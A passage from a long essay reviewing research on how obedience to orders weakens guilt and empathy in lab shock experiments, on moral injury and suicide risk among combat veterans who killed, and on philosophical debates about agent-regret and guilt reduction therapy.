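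Several brain regions that usually respond to other people's pain, including the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, responded less when agents gave a shock under orders than when they chose to give it. Agents also rated the ordered shocks as less painful, even though the researchers had told them the intensity never changed. They said they felt less responsible, less bad and less sorry. A "guilt signature", a pattern of activity across the brain that researchers associate with guilt, was also weaker.

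So the response to another person's pain weakens during obedience, at least when the pain is mild. But the comparison includes only people who freely shocked a stranger for five cents at least some of the time, because anyone who always refused provides no free shocks to compare with the ordered ones. In a later study, the same group had to drop 12 of 40 participants from the brain analysis because those participants had given too few shocks. The reduction is therefore best established for people who had little objection to hurting someone, and we know least about those for whom the orders would have overridden a norm against it.

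Inferring a feeling from a brain region is also risky, since the insula and the anterior cingulate are active in many mental states. Whole-brain signatures are more specific, but they too need interpreting. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, the 2016 paper that introduced a signature for seeing others in pain, concludes that this seems to use different circuitry from feeling pain ourselves. A weaker response may mean that the agent thought less about the victim's state of mind, or that she paid less attention to the screen because she had nothing to decide. The evidence that guilt fell is a little better, because the agents' own reports agree with the scans.

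In *Obedience to authority reduces cognitive conflict before an action*, Caspar and Pech (2024) measured midfrontal theta, a brain rhythm that tends to rise when people face competing options, just before the key press. They found less of it before ordered shocks than before free ones. This is weak evidence against a pull to stop, because the rhythm would probably fall even if the agent's norm were untouched. An agent under orders can do as she is told instead of weighing money against pain on every trial, as a free agent must.

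A better way to isolate the norm is to keep the instructions the same and vary what they require. Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023), in *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, told participants to shred coffee beans, a paper crane and live beetles in a grinder that, unknown to them, left the beetles unharmed. In their first experiment, 22 of 23 people followed the order to kill. When the experimenter reminded people that the decision was theirs, only 7 of 22 did.

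Participants reported more arousal and less pleasure after the beetles than after the beans or the crane. In a second experiment, those who complied also had higher skin conductance, a sign of bodily arousal, and said they felt more agency and responsibility after killing the beetles. The instructions can't explain this, because the experimenter gave them for every object. Disgust might explain the arousal, but it doesn't explain well why people felt more responsible. These results are compatible with Caspar's, because orders may reduce a person's reaction compared with free choice and still leave enough of it to trouble him.

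### Soldiers, Rwandans and people who refuse

Soldiers follow orders routinely, so the effect might differ in them. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (2020) reports that junior cadets gave long time estimates whether they were under orders or choosing freely. Their sense of agency was already low when they chose freely, so orders made no difference. The researchers attribute this to the military environment, partly because civilians who thought they would suit army life did not show the same pattern. This evidence is indirect, and testing the same people before and after they enlist would be more convincing.

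Officer cadets seem closer to civilians in their agency-related brain activity. AlphaGalileo's *Do we feel less moral responsibility when following orders?* describes a brain-imaging comparison of 19 officer cadets with 24 civilians. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the comparison found similar patterns of this activity in both groups.

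Almost nobody refused orders in the early experiments, so those experiments could not show what distinguishes people who do. For *On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context* (2022), Caspar and two colleagues recruited people from the first generation born after the Rwandan genocide, 72 in Rwanda and 72 in Belgium. Participants refused more often if, when they did obey, their brains responded more strongly to the victim's pain and they felt more responsible. Le and Caspar add that a stronger conflict signal before obeying was also associated with more refusals. These participants seem to have felt a pull to stop even on trials where they obeyed, and to have acted on it on other trials.

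Tricoche, Rovai and Caspar (2024), in *When the brain says “No!”*, scanned 57 young adults in a Brussels hospital. In pilot sessions no one refused, so the experimenter began telling participants that they were not obliged to follow his instructions. Fourteen people then refused more than 90% of the orders to give a shock. Five others gave shocks on most of the trials when he ordered them not to. The victim was an actor, and the researchers had secretly lowered the shocks until they no longer hurt, so any participant who suspected this had less reason to object.

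People who showed more activity in certain brain regions after obeying an order to shock someone tended to refuse more often overall, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6. These estimates are imprecise, since in a sample of about 50 people, an observed correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.65. A person's brain response to one shock did not predict whether they refused on the next trial. The correlation may therefore reflect a lasting difference between kinder and less kind people rather than a process in which seeing pain leads someone to stop.

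Civilians who refused more often also gave more weight to moral reasons when questioned afterwards, but how bad or sorry they had felt was unrelated to how often they refused. When Tricoche and colleagues gave the same task to 53 Belgian officer cadets, the cadets refused less than the civilians, and their refusals correlated with both moral reasons and feelings. The correlation with feeling sorry was 0.54 in one run of the task and 0.65 in the other. In the terms used for persistence, refusal was associated with a standing judgement in both groups, and also with something like a pull to stop in the cadets. The civilians kept the money they earned from shocks, but the cadets had to give theirs to charity, so refusing meant depriving a good cause. This difference could also have affected the groups' choices.

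### A weaker signal or a weaker norm

There are two ways to read the reduced response under orders. The norm may be intact but receive a weaker signal, because the agent registers less of the victim's pain and less of her own part in it. Or the norm itself may count for less while the orders are in force. A simple model shows why the two are hard to tell apart:

objection = weight of the norm × strength of the signal

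Suppose, with invented figures, that a person acting freely gives the norm a weight of 0.6 and receives a signal of 10, so her objection is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If her objection falls to 3 under orders, the signal may have dropped to 5 or the weight to 0.3.

The lower pain ratings in the 2020 study are direct evidence that the signal weakens. The drop in guilt doesn't favour either reading, because a person who perceives less pain and feels less responsible should feel less guilty even if she holds the norm as firmly as before. She may also sincerely judge that the experimenter is more to blame, which is still a moral judgement.

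The signal may also weaken when nobody is under orders. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) scanned people who told someone else to give the shock. Some decided this freely (commanders), and others passed on the experimenter's order (intermediaries). Both responded less to the victim's pain than the agents in the 2020 study, who had pressed the key themselves. The commanders were not following orders, so their weaker response probably came from having someone else give the shock. However, this comparison is across two separate studies, and only 23 people in the 2022 study had usable scans. The paper acknowledges that with so few people, the researchers could have detected only a large difference between commanders and intermediaries.

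Premise 4 of the inference from guilt is that the person accepted the norm when he acted. The choice between the readings matters here because only on the weaker-signal reading did he hold the norm at full strength while he was breaking it. Guilt could arrive late on either reading, once the orders end and he can think about the victim properly or the norm regains its weight. John Smail's remark that My Lai hurt him more later than it did at the time therefore fits both readings.

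To decide between them, researchers would have to keep the orders in force and restore the signal to its free-choice level. Telling agents that the shocks are equally strong would not be enough, since the 2020 participants knew that. The victim might describe the pain after each shock, and the experimenter might tell the agent that she will have to answer for the shocks, until her ratings of the victim's pain and her sense of responsibility match those she gives when free. The norm was intact if her guilt and refusals then return to the free-choice level, and had weakened if they stay low. Milgram ran a crude version of this test when he moved the learner into the same room and more people refused. This suggests that their norm still had some weight under orders, but he did not measure the signal, so he could not tell whether the norm had its full weight.

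A simpler test would be to interrupt a run of orders and ask the agent to judge a stranger in a written story who freely shocks someone for five cents. Her verdict should depend little on how strongly she registers her own victim's pain. If she judges the stranger more leniently than she does during a run of free choices, the orders have probably weakened the norm. Even a clear result would apply only to mild shocks between consenting volunteers, and an order to kill might affect the brain signal and the norm differently.

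## Combat veterans who killed: what moral injury research has found

Experimenters can't order a volunteer to kill someone, so most evidence about how people live with having killed comes from war veterans. To use it, researchers need to know both what a soldier did and whether he thought it was wrong, but few studies have recorded both. Surveys of moral injury usually leave out what the soldier did, and studies of killing usually leave out whether he thought it was wrong.

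### From betrayal to transgression

The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay introduced the term "moral injury" in 1994, in a book that compared Vietnam veterans with Homer's Achilles, who was wronged by his commander Agamemnon. Shay attributed the injury to betrayal by someone with legitimate authority, who violates what is right when lives are at stake. The soldier loses his trust in others and, in Shay's phrase, his character comes undone. Paul Meadlo's rage at Lieutenant Calley after My Lai would fit this description.

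In 2009 the psychologist Brett Litz and his colleagues broadened the idea to include the soldier's own conduct. On their definition, moral injury can follow from committing, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about acts that violate deeply held moral beliefs. They called these acts "potentially morally injurious events" because many people go through one without lasting harm. *Moral Injury* (Litz and Walker, 2025) also includes victims of such acts. *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* (VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the term to still more kinds of victim.

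A broad definition makes sense in a clinic, where patients need help whoever did the wrong, but less sense for studying overridden norms, because a person overrides his own norm only by acting, or by failing to act when he could have. A soldier may stay bitter for life because his commander covered up a killing. His bitterness is good evidence that he has a norm about what commanders should do, but the commander broke it. The same is true of a soldier who watched an atrocity he could not stop. A total that combines these men with those who acted against their own beliefs will therefore exaggerate how often an overridden norm leaves a lasting injury.

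### Measuring the event and the injury

For years most researchers used the Moral Injury Events Scale, which Bill Nash, an expert on combat stress, wrote for a study of US Marines. Respondents rate their agreement with each of nine statements on a scale from 1 to 6. The first six statements form three pairs, each with one statement about an experience and one about being troubled by it. The three experiences are acting against one's own moral code, failing to act, and seeing others do wrong. The last three statements are about betrayal by leaders, fellow service members and people outside the military.

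Many researchers added up the answers and treated the total as a measure of injury. Suppose one veteran strongly agrees (6 points each) with the three betrayal statements and strongly disagrees (1 point each) with the other six, for a total of 24. Another strongly agrees that he acted against his code, that this troubles him and that he failed to act when he should have, and strongly disagrees with the rest. He also scores 24, though only the second veteran reports overriding a norm.

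The newer Moral Injury Outcome Scale, which Litz developed with an international group, measures the event and the injury separately. Litz writes in *Moral injury* (2025) that the group based it on about 150 interviews with service members and veterans in five countries. Respondents first say whether they have had a stressful experience in which they did something against their moral code, saw someone else do so, or were directly affected by what someone did. They then choose the worst experience and rate 14 statements about the past month from 0 to 4. Finally, they report how much the symptoms interfere with work, relationships and other areas of life.

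Seven of the 14 statements are about shame, such as "I blame myself", "I am not the good person I thought I was" and "People would hate me if they really knew me". The other seven are about broken trust, such as "I have lost faith in humanity" and "I am angry all the time".

Only the statement "I blame myself" comes close to guilt over a particular act. No statement covers whether the veteran wishes he had acted differently or wants to make amends, so the scale can't identify remorse. The scoring makes guilt even harder to find, because a total of 31 or more counts as moral injury but the seven shame statements can contribute at most 4 points each, or 28 in all. A veteran who agrees as strongly as possible with all of them, but rejects all the statements about broken trust, falls short of the cutoff.

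The survey's opening question is more useful than the total score for judging whether a norm persists. A veteran who answers that he did something against his moral code still judges the act wrong, at least on the day of the survey. Someone who thinks he violated no moral standard, as Kenneth Hodges did about My Lai, will answer no and will not rate the 14 statements. The survey therefore groups men who have lost the norm, or never had it, with men who did nothing they might regret.

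### How common it is

In *The prevalence of moral distress and moral injury among U.S. veterans* (2025), Litz, Walker and colleagues gave the newer scale to a nationally representative sample of 3,002 veterans. About 45% reported a potentially morally injurious event, and 5.9% of the whole sample scored high enough for moral injury. Another 4.1% scored 26 to 30, which the researchers call moral distress, a milder form.

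The researchers sorted people by their worst event. The last column below is a calculation from their weighted percentages.

| Worst event | Share of veterans who reported any event | Share of that group with moral injury |
|---|---|---|
| Witnessing what others did | 45% | about 8% |
| Being directly affected by what others did | 40% | about 14% |
| Own act or failure to act | 14% | about 28% |

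Veterans whose worst event was something they had done themselves were the most likely to have moral injury, but they were a small group and made up only 30% of the cases. Overall, 5.9% of veterans had moral injury, and about 1.8% had it mainly because of their own conduct.

The 28% can include veterans who did not kill anyone. The events did not have to happen during military service, so a veteran whose worst act was an affair would count. The figure is also a rough estimate because it is based on 35 people. Without the weighting that adjusts the sample to match the veteran population, it would be 19%.

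Other surveys give different figures for veterans' own acts. In two earlier national studies that used the Moral Injury Events Scale, 10.8% to 18.8% of veterans reported transgressions of their own, and 25.5% to 41.1% reported betrayal. Litz and Walker attribute the differences to how strongly veterans had to agree with a statement on the scale before each research team counted the event.

In a later survey, the psychologist Shira Maguen and colleagues counted every type of event that veterans reported, whereas Litz and colleagues classified only the worst. They put wrongful acts at 40% and failures to act at 34%. Using another new questionnaire, the Moral Injury and Distress Scale, they found moral injury in 6.5% of veterans, which is close to Litz's figure, although the two scales define the condition differently.

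### Killing and later symptoms

Other researchers ask veterans whether they killed anyone and compare the symptoms of those who did with those of veterans who did not. The main difficulty is that soldiers who kill have usually also been in the worst of the fighting, so danger and gore might explain any extra symptoms.

Maguen has led several of these studies. UCSF's *Killing in war associated with PTSD and behavioral and adjustment problems* (2009) reports her work on a survey of 1,200 Vietnam veterans. Decades after the war, veterans who had killed had more post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), more violent behaviour and more trouble with daily life than those who had not. Maguen concluded that the effects of killing strongly outweighed those of simply being in combat.

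Her next large study does not support that comparison. For *The Impact of Reported Direct and Indirect Killing on Mental Health Symptoms* (2010), Maguen, Lucenko and colleagues analysed the health screening of 2,797 soldiers who had returned from Iraq. Forty per cent said they had killed someone in combat or had reason to believe that others had died because of their actions. In a model that included killing, combat exposure and background, the standardised coefficient for PTSD symptoms was 0.07 for killing and 0.26 for combat exposure. Soldiers who reported killing scored only about a seventh of a standard deviation higher than soldiers with similar combat exposure and background who did not.

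Killing also predicted slightly more alcohol abuse and anger, and raised the odds of relationship problems by 47%. It did not predict depression.

The estimate for PTSD could be too high, because the researchers measured combat exposure with only three questions, about being wounded, seeing dead bodies and seeing someone killed. Soldiers who gave the same answers may have been through very different amounts of fighting, so some of the apparent effect of killing may come from heavier combat. The estimate could also be too low. A soldier who shoots a man at close range also sees someone killed, so controlling for that experience may remove some of the effect of killing him.

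The PTSD measure also provides little evidence about guilt. It consisted of four yes-or-no questions about reliving the experience, avoiding reminders, feeling numb and being constantly on guard. A soldier could answer yes to all four because someone nearly killed him. The result shows that killing is associated with slightly more distress, but not that the distress comes from violating a norm.

The best longitudinal evidence comes from Khan, Campbell-Sills and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Responsibility for the Death of Others and Postdeployment Mental Health*. They followed 4,645 US soldiers who went to Afghanistan in 2012, and surveyed them once before deployment and three times afterwards. The soldiers were asked about killing within about three weeks of their return, before they had much time to revise their memories. About 23% said they were responsible for someone's death.

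The analysis adjusted for the soldiers' earlier mental disorders and for combat stress, using a seven-item measure that left out killing. Responsibility for a death was not clearly associated with PTSD at two to three months (odds ratio 1.23, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.63), but it was at eight to nine months (odds ratio 1.42, 1.09 to 1.86). For a soldier whose risk of PTSD would otherwise be 11%, an odds ratio of 1.42 means a risk of about 15%. Responsibility for a death did not clearly predict depression or problems with daily functioning at either time.

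Khan and colleagues suggest that help soon after soldiers return might prevent problems that would otherwise appear months later. Their figures do not establish such a delay, because the two confidence intervals overlap heavily and the effect may have been much the same at both times. A delay would, however, fit John Smail's remark that My Lai hurt him more afterwards than at the time. About 7,700 of the soldiers who completed the first survey deployed, and the analysis includes the 60% of them who answered every later survey, with weights to correct for dropout.

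The study surveyed soldiers before they deployed, so it could also have tested premise 4, that a soldier already accepted the norm when he acted. The researchers measured the soldiers' mental health at that point but did not ask which killings they believed would be wrong. Their answers would have been far better evidence than what a veteran remembers believing, because they did not yet have anything to excuse.

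### Horror, guilt and the identity of the victim

Rachel MacNair's *Perpetration-Induced Traumatic Stress in Combat Veterans* (2002) used the same national survey of Vietnam veterans to compare those who said they were directly involved in atrocities with those who said they had only seen them. PTSD scores were higher among those who said they were directly involved. Both groups had seen terrible things, so this is better evidence that a person's own part matters than a comparison of killers with everyone else. But the men who took part may have been closer to the victims or more troubled before the war.

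If soldiers hold a norm against killing civilians, they should feel more distress after killing a civilian than after killing an enemy fighter. Studies of later wars give this some support. Kok, Dux and colleagues (2023) found that killing a noncombatant was associated with PTSD symptoms among 875 soldiers who had been in Afghanistan. Khan and colleagues could not conclude much about civilian deaths, because only 80 of the soldiers they studied reported being responsible for one, and most of those 80 had also killed an enemy.

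Even a clear difference between the effects of killing civilians and killing enemies would not prove that soldiers had overridden a norm. Many civilians die because a soldier misjudges a car at a checkpoint or fires at the wrong house. He may feel agent-regret rather than guilt over a broken rule. None of these surveys asked whether the soldier knew he was shooting at a civilian.

### Suicidal thoughts and attempts

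Khan and colleagues combined suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and self-injury without suicidal intent into one measure. Responsibility for a death had little association with this measure at two to three months, but at eight to nine months the odds ratio was 1.55 (1.03 to 2.33), which would raise a 6% risk to about 9%. For enemy deaths alone, the odds ratio was 1.46 and the interval included no effect (0.97 to 2.20). These associations don't establish that suicidal feelings are self-punishment for killing, though Varnado Simpson's suicide may suggest it.

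LeardMann, Matsuno and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Combat Experiences With Suicide Attempts Among Active-Duty US Service Members*, used medical records to track suicide attempts among 57,841 people who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. Over an average of 5.6 years, 235 of them attempted suicide. Of the 1,467 who had reported being directly responsible for a noncombatant's death, 14 attempted suicide, or about one in 105, compared with one in 255 among everyone else.

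After adjustment for background and mental health at enrolment, people responsible for a noncombatant's death attempted suicide at 1.81 times the rate of others (1.04 to 3.16). For those responsible for an enemy's death, the rate was 1.38 times as high (0.96 to 1.98). The higher figure for noncombatant deaths is what we would expect from a norm against killing civilians, but the intervals overlap so much that the true effects could be equal. The researchers analysed each combat experience separately, without adjusting for other combat exposure, so these figures may partly reflect heavier fighting. Being attacked or ambushed, which need not cause guilt, also raised the rate of attempts by 55%.

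Measures of moral injury are more directly related to suicidal feelings. In *Moral injury is independently associated with suicidal ideation and suicide attempt*, Griffin, Maguen and colleagues (2025) studied 1,232 veterans, healthcare workers and first responders and found that common mental health problems did not explain the association. Litz and Walker also describe a five-year study in which people more frequently exposed to morally injurious events reported more severe guilt and a higher risk of suicide, especially if they struggled to forgive themselves.

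These results fit the idea that guilt can be dangerous, but they don't show what the guilt is about. Some of the events were things other people did, and someone who is already suicidal may judge his past more harshly.

### Moral injury and fear-based post-traumatic stress

On the traditional account, PTSD comes from fear. A person nearly dies and afterwards reacts as if the danger might return, staying on guard and avoiding anything that recalls it. Moral injury centres on guilt, shame, disgust or lost trust, and it can affect people who were not in danger themselves, such as a soldier who might have been safe when he shot an unarmed prisoner.

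The clearest evidence for the distinction comes from comparing kinds of event. Litz and Walker describe a 2018 study in which people who reported their own transgressions had more guilt, self-blame and sadness than people who reported other morally injurious events. This suggests that distress doesn't depend only on how frightening or gruesome an event was. But the first group also relived the event more often, which is a classic symptom of PTSD.

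In practice, moral injury and PTSD mostly occur together. In Litz and colleagues' survey, veterans with moral injury averaged 41.6 out of 80 on a standard PTSD checklist, while those who reported an event but had neither moral injury nor moral distress averaged 8.6. Depression scores were also about four times as high in the first group. *Moral injury among U.S. combat veterans with and without PTSD and depression* (2022) found that, of the combat veterans with probable PTSD in a national sample of 1,321, about 72% had experienced potentially morally injurious events, though only about a third of those veterans reported acts of their own.

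The Moral Injury Outcome Scale makes moral injury look more distinct from PTSD and depression than the evidence warrants. Its developers deliberately left out anything from the interviews that overlapped with either condition, so the difference between its statements and those on a PTSD checklist is not evidence that the conditions are separate. Litz acknowledges that the developers have not tested whether scores on the scale identify something distinct from PTSD and depression, or whether they improve predictions. Griffin and colleagues' suicide findings are some evidence that moral injury does add something beyond PTSD and depression.

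The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual now includes moral problems. According to the veterans' organisation DAV, a September 2025 update defines them as including experiences that disrupt a person's understanding of right and wrong, or their sense that they, other people or institutions are good. The manual lists moral problems as something that may need a clinician's attention, not as a mental disorder. Because the definition covers doubts about one's own goodness as well as doubts about institutions, a record of a moral problem will not show whether the patient did wrong or suffered it.

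### How firm the science is

Litz is now one of the field's harshest critics. He counts 2,569 publications since 2009 with "moral injury" in the title. Only 331 were peer-reviewed empirical studies, and only 98 of those measured either morally injurious events or their effects. In their own search, Litz and Walker found 86 empirical studies focused on the subject. They judged 14 of these to have acceptable internal validity, though they admit the process was subjective. None of the 14 could measure moral injury itself, because no adequate scale existed yet.

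He complains that researchers do not agree on what moral injury is or what causes it, so they mostly look for associations instead of testing predictions. He and Walker theorize that people evolved to depend on close groups, and that moral injury is the lasting pain of losing one's place in such a group or one's trust in it.

If that theory is right, suffering is less useful as evidence of a surviving norm. A man might feel the pain of exclusion because his family recoils from what he did, even if he thinks he was right. A veteran who agrees that people would hate him if they knew him might be condemning himself or just predicting their reaction.

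Litz is mainly concerned with measurement. Earlier studies found that trauma survivors' reports of what had happened to them changed as their symptoms changed. A veteran may likewise remember more transgressions when he is doing badly, and his suffering will then seem to result from events that it helped him recall. Military records reduce this problem. In a reanalysis of 248 Vietnam veterans described by Psychiatric News, Bruce Dohrenwend and colleagues measured combat exposure partly from unit records. But such records are unlikely to show whether a veteran thought what he did was wrong.

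Litz adds that researchers, clinicians and journalists treat exploratory findings as confirmed. They write that soldiers "have" moral injury when the soldiers have only agreed with statements on a questionnaire. His own survey is open to a related objection, because it sets the cutoff for moral injury at one and a half standard deviations above the average of a reference group. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7% of that group will be above the cutoff however much or little its members suffer. The survey can therefore show which kinds of event lead to higher scores, but it is a poor guide to how many veterans are injured. However, the researchers report that 82% of their moral injury cases had serious difficulty in at least one area of life, which suggests that the high scores reflect real suffering.

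Litz is also not a neutral judge of the scales, because he helped create one of them. He faults its main rival, the Moral Injury and Distress Scale, because 16 of its 18 statements concern the aftermath of a person's own acts or failures to act. That is a fair criticism of a general measure of moral injury, but that focus makes the scale better suited to the narrower question of whether people suffer for overriding their norms. A different weakness is that people's scores shifted noticeably when they retook it after two weeks (the correlation was 0.68).

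Despite his warnings, Litz writes that moral injury "clearly has incremental explanatory and clinical validity", but the same passage goes on to say that researchers have yet to prove it. He may be right, but his confidence seems to come from treating veterans and not from the published data.

### Killers without lasting injury

These studies support an after-effect more than the other two signs of persistence. Veterans who killed have somewhat more symptoms than comparable veterans who did not, and people who report their own transgressions feel more guilt and self-blame than people who report those of others. The surveys also record a standing judgement, but only as of the day the veteran answers. They contain almost nothing about a pull to stop, because none of the researchers measured what soldiers felt when they fired.

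Most veterans who have killed do not seem to develop a lasting disorder. UCSF's *Killing in War Leaves Veterans with Lasting Psychological Scars, Study Finds* (2016), which describes Maguen's interviews with veterans who had killed, notes that not all of them feel guilt, though for some the guilt and shame last for decades. Donoho, Bonanno and colleagues (2017) estimated that 80% of service members with combat exposure stayed resilient over ten years, compared with nearly 90% of those without it. They did not report separately on those who had killed, but if the effect of killing is as small as Khan and colleagues found, most of that group would still not have PTSD.

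Many of the soldiers who stayed calm after killing had probably not overridden a norm at all. In Khan and colleagues' study, 97% of those responsible for a death had killed an enemy combatant, and most soldiers accept that war permits this. A soldier who thinks he was allowed to kill an armed enemy will probably stay calm afterwards even if his norm against murder is intact, so his calm is not evidence that the norm had eroded or had never been strong.

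The veterans in Litz and colleagues' survey whose worst event was their own act are more relevant, because they said it went against their moral code. About 57% of them (two-thirds without weighting) had neither moral injury nor moral distress. These people still condemned what they had done, so their norm had survived, or they had since recovered or acquired it, but they had not had severe symptoms in the past month. The average age of this group is not published, but the survey's veterans without moral injury or distress were about 61 on average, and some in this group may have made amends or forgiven themselves long before. Others may have felt ordinary, proportionate guilt that never came near the cutoff.

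These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the absence of lasting injury should count. Suppose that 28% of people whose norm persists have moral injury, as in the survey, and that 5% of people whose norm has eroded reach the same score for other reasons. The 5% is invented. If persistence and erosion were equally likely to begin with, the odds become:

- moral injury present: 1:1 × (0.28 ÷ 0.05) = 5.6:1, or about 85% for persistence
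- moral injury absent: 1:1 × (0.72 ÷ 0.95) = 0.76:1, or about 43%

Learning that a veteran has no lasting injury should therefore lower the estimate only from 50% to about 43%. Outright approval of the killing, such as Hodges expressed, would be stronger evidence of erosion, but the surveys do not record it.

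## Guilt when no norm was broken, and what treatment assumes about it

Some soldiers suffer over killings that they believe war permitted, and other people suffer over deaths they caused by pure accident. If that suffering is guilt, a person can feel guilty without having broken a norm, and a veteran's pain is weaker evidence of what he believed when he acted. Philosophers have debated such cases for decades, and therapists have to decide whether to question a patient's guilt or accept it.

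### The lorry driver

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman, 2014) specifies that the driver is sober, attentive and keeping to a safe speed when the child darts out. Williams expected the driver to feel something like self-reproach anyway, and called this agent-regret. Anyone can regret the child's death, but only the driver can regret it as something he did.

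Williams thought that other people would try to console the driver, but would have doubts about him if he got over the death too easily. In a passage that the legal scholar Voyiakis quotes, Williams writes that the driver's special relation to the death "cannot merely be eliminated by the consideration that it was not his fault".

Agent-regret is easy to mistake for guilt. The driver goes over the accident, wishes he had taken another road and may want to do something for the parents. But he can wish this without thinking he ought to have taken it, since he had no reason to. He feels no guilt in the narrow sense, which includes a judgement that one broke one's own standard. An observer who knows only that he is tormented and wants to make amends could easily conclude that he had overridden a norm.

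Perhaps he did break a norm, if he holds himself to a rule against killing children that makes no exception for accidents. Some people may have a rule that strict. We could find out by asking what he would think of another driver in the same position. If he would excuse the other driver, his rule probably allows for accidents, and his pain comes from his connection with the death.

In real cases, it is often less clear whether a norm was broken. Litz and Walker begin their review of moral injury with a man who parked his car and opened the door without checking the mirror. A child on a bicycle hit the door and later died. The man broke a norm of care, but other drivers skip the same check, hit nobody and forget about it. He was no more careless than they were, so most of his extra suffering must come from the death. The strength of a person's guilt is therefore a poor guide to how badly he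 thinks he behaved.

### Survivor guilt and lawful killing

A soldier whose friend dies beside him may feel guilty for being alive. Clinicians distinguish this survivor guilt from guilt about one's own acts. *Action-guilt, survivor-guilt, and depression in combat-related PTSD* assessed the two with separate items from a standard interview.

Survivor guilt can take different forms. A soldier who swapped seats with a friend before a bomb went off may feel that he should have died instead, although he doesn't think swapping seats was wrong. Another soldier may think that he broke a norm when he stopped watching the rooftops, and that his friend died as a result.

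That norm can be very demanding. *A Controlled Trial of Adaptive Disclosure–Enhanced to Improve Functioning* (Litz, Yeterian and colleagues, 2024) describes a "sacred expectation" that service members will protect one another, and compares losing a comrade to losing a child to violence. A soldier can do everything possible to protect the others and still lose a friend. He has kept the norm if it requires only that effort, but he has broken it if it requires bringing everyone home, which he may have had no way to do.

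Suppose a soldier shoots an armed man who is about to shoot him. He thinks he was right and would do it again, but the man's face haunts him for years. He may be feeling horror or agent-regret. Or his norm against killing may still have applied when he fired, even though his right to defend himself outweighed it. Williams argued for this kind of view.

### Williams's argument from regret

In *Ethical consistency*, first published in 1965, Williams compares moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. Someone who finds that two of his beliefs cannot both be true, and decides which one is true, gives up the other. But someone who wants to go to a concert and also to see a friend may choose the concert and still wish he had seen the friend.

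Williams argued that moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon may be sure that he acted for the best and still feel terrible regret. On Williams's account, he feels it because he had an obligation to his daughter, which a stronger obligation defeated but did not cancel. Philosophers call what is left over a moral remainder.

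One might object that two obligations cannot both be real if nobody could fulfil both. The objection runs as follows:

1. Agamemnon ought to spare his daughter.
2. He ought to get the fleet to Troy.
3. If he ought to do each of two things, he ought to do both.
4. If he ought to do something, he can do it.
5. So he can do both, which is false.

Williams rejected step 3, which logicians call agglomeration. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, defends Williams's account of moral conflict but finds this solution too crude. Without step 3, if a soldier ought to clean his rifle and also ought to write a report, we could not infer that he ought to do both. Beirlaen makes the step conditional on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which blocks the step in Agamemnon's case. Both solutions make it consistent to hold that a defeated obligation survives, but they don't show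 that it does, so the argument still depends on regret.

Regret may be fitting when no duty remains. Suppose a medic has enough blood for one of two dying men and gives it to the one more likely to live. The medic is right to grieve for the other man, because a life was lost, but it doesn't follow that he still had a duty to give that man the blood. Fives (2024) similarly argues that even if obligations can conflict in the way Williams describes, Williams needs a further argument for why someone should regret not acting on an overridden reason.

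Regret may also reflect only good character. People who take promises seriously tend to feel bad about breaking one, even when they had to. Williams himself found such regret reassuring. But a person may be better for having this tendency even if he sometimes feels bad about an act that breached no obligation.

Williams might reply that a defeated obligation still leaves something owed. Someone who misses a meeting with a friend because he stopped to help at a car crash owes the friend an explanation. This supports his view somewhat, but the duty to explain may be a new one, created by the friend's wasted evening. The lorry driver may also feel that he owes the parents something, although no obligation was defeated in his case.

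The choice between these explanations affects what regret shows about the soldier who killed in self-defence:

- If Williams is right, the soldier's norm against killing applied to the shooting and lost to another norm. It was an override, and his regret is an after-effect of the norm. But he doesn't think the shooting was wrong overall, so he has no standing judgement against it.
- If he is grieving over a loss, his regret shows that he valued the man's life. He need not have overridden any norm.
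- If his regret comes from good character, it is evidence that he holds a general norm against killing. That norm may include an exception for self-defence, in which case he did not override it.

Regret after a justified act is reasonable evidence that a person still cares about what a norm protects, but much weaker evidence that the norm applied to the act.

### Questioning the guilt

Therapists have to treat patients before philosophers settle this question. Trauma-informed guilt reduction therapy is a six-session treatment in which the therapist and patient examine whether the patient's guilt rests on a mistake. Norman (2022), one of its developers, explains in *Trauma-Informed Guilt Reduction Therapy* that the first two sessions teach patients how guilt and shame work, the next two examine the patient's own guilt, and the last two concern values.

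Suppose a sergeant sent a vehicle down a road where a bomb killed its crew, and he believes he should have known. In one of the middle sessions, the therapist would ask what he knew that morning. This is meant to counter hindsight bias, the tendency to think one could have foreseen what one only learned later. They would then go through his other options and how each might have turned out. Norman writes that patients often realise they had no good option. The therapist would also ask what else contributed to the deaths, and whether the sergeant intended them. Between sessions, the sergeant would keep a log of the thoughts that make him feel guilty.

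The therapist does not try to talk the patient out of his values. Norman thinks some patients suffer as a way of expressing a value they believe they violated. In the last sessions, the patient identifies that value and plans better ways to live by it. This part of the treatment makes sense only if he still holds the value.

*A clinical trial comparing trauma-informed guilt reduction therapy (TrIGR)* (2022) reports a randomised trial with 145 veterans who felt guilty about a traumatic event during deployment to Iraq or Afghanistan. The comparison group received supportive care, in which patients choose what to talk about and the therapist offers no particular strategies. Guilt fell in both groups, but much more with guilt reduction therapy (d = 0.92, where 0.8 is conventionally large). In the guilt reduction group, 50% lost their PTSD diagnosis and 54% had a meaningful improvement in depression,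 compared with 14% and 27% in the supportive care group. Quality of life did not change in either group.

Supportive care is a fairly easy treatment to outperform, as Norman acknowledges when she calls it a passive control. The result shows that working on guilt helps more than sympathetic listening does, but not which part of the work helped.

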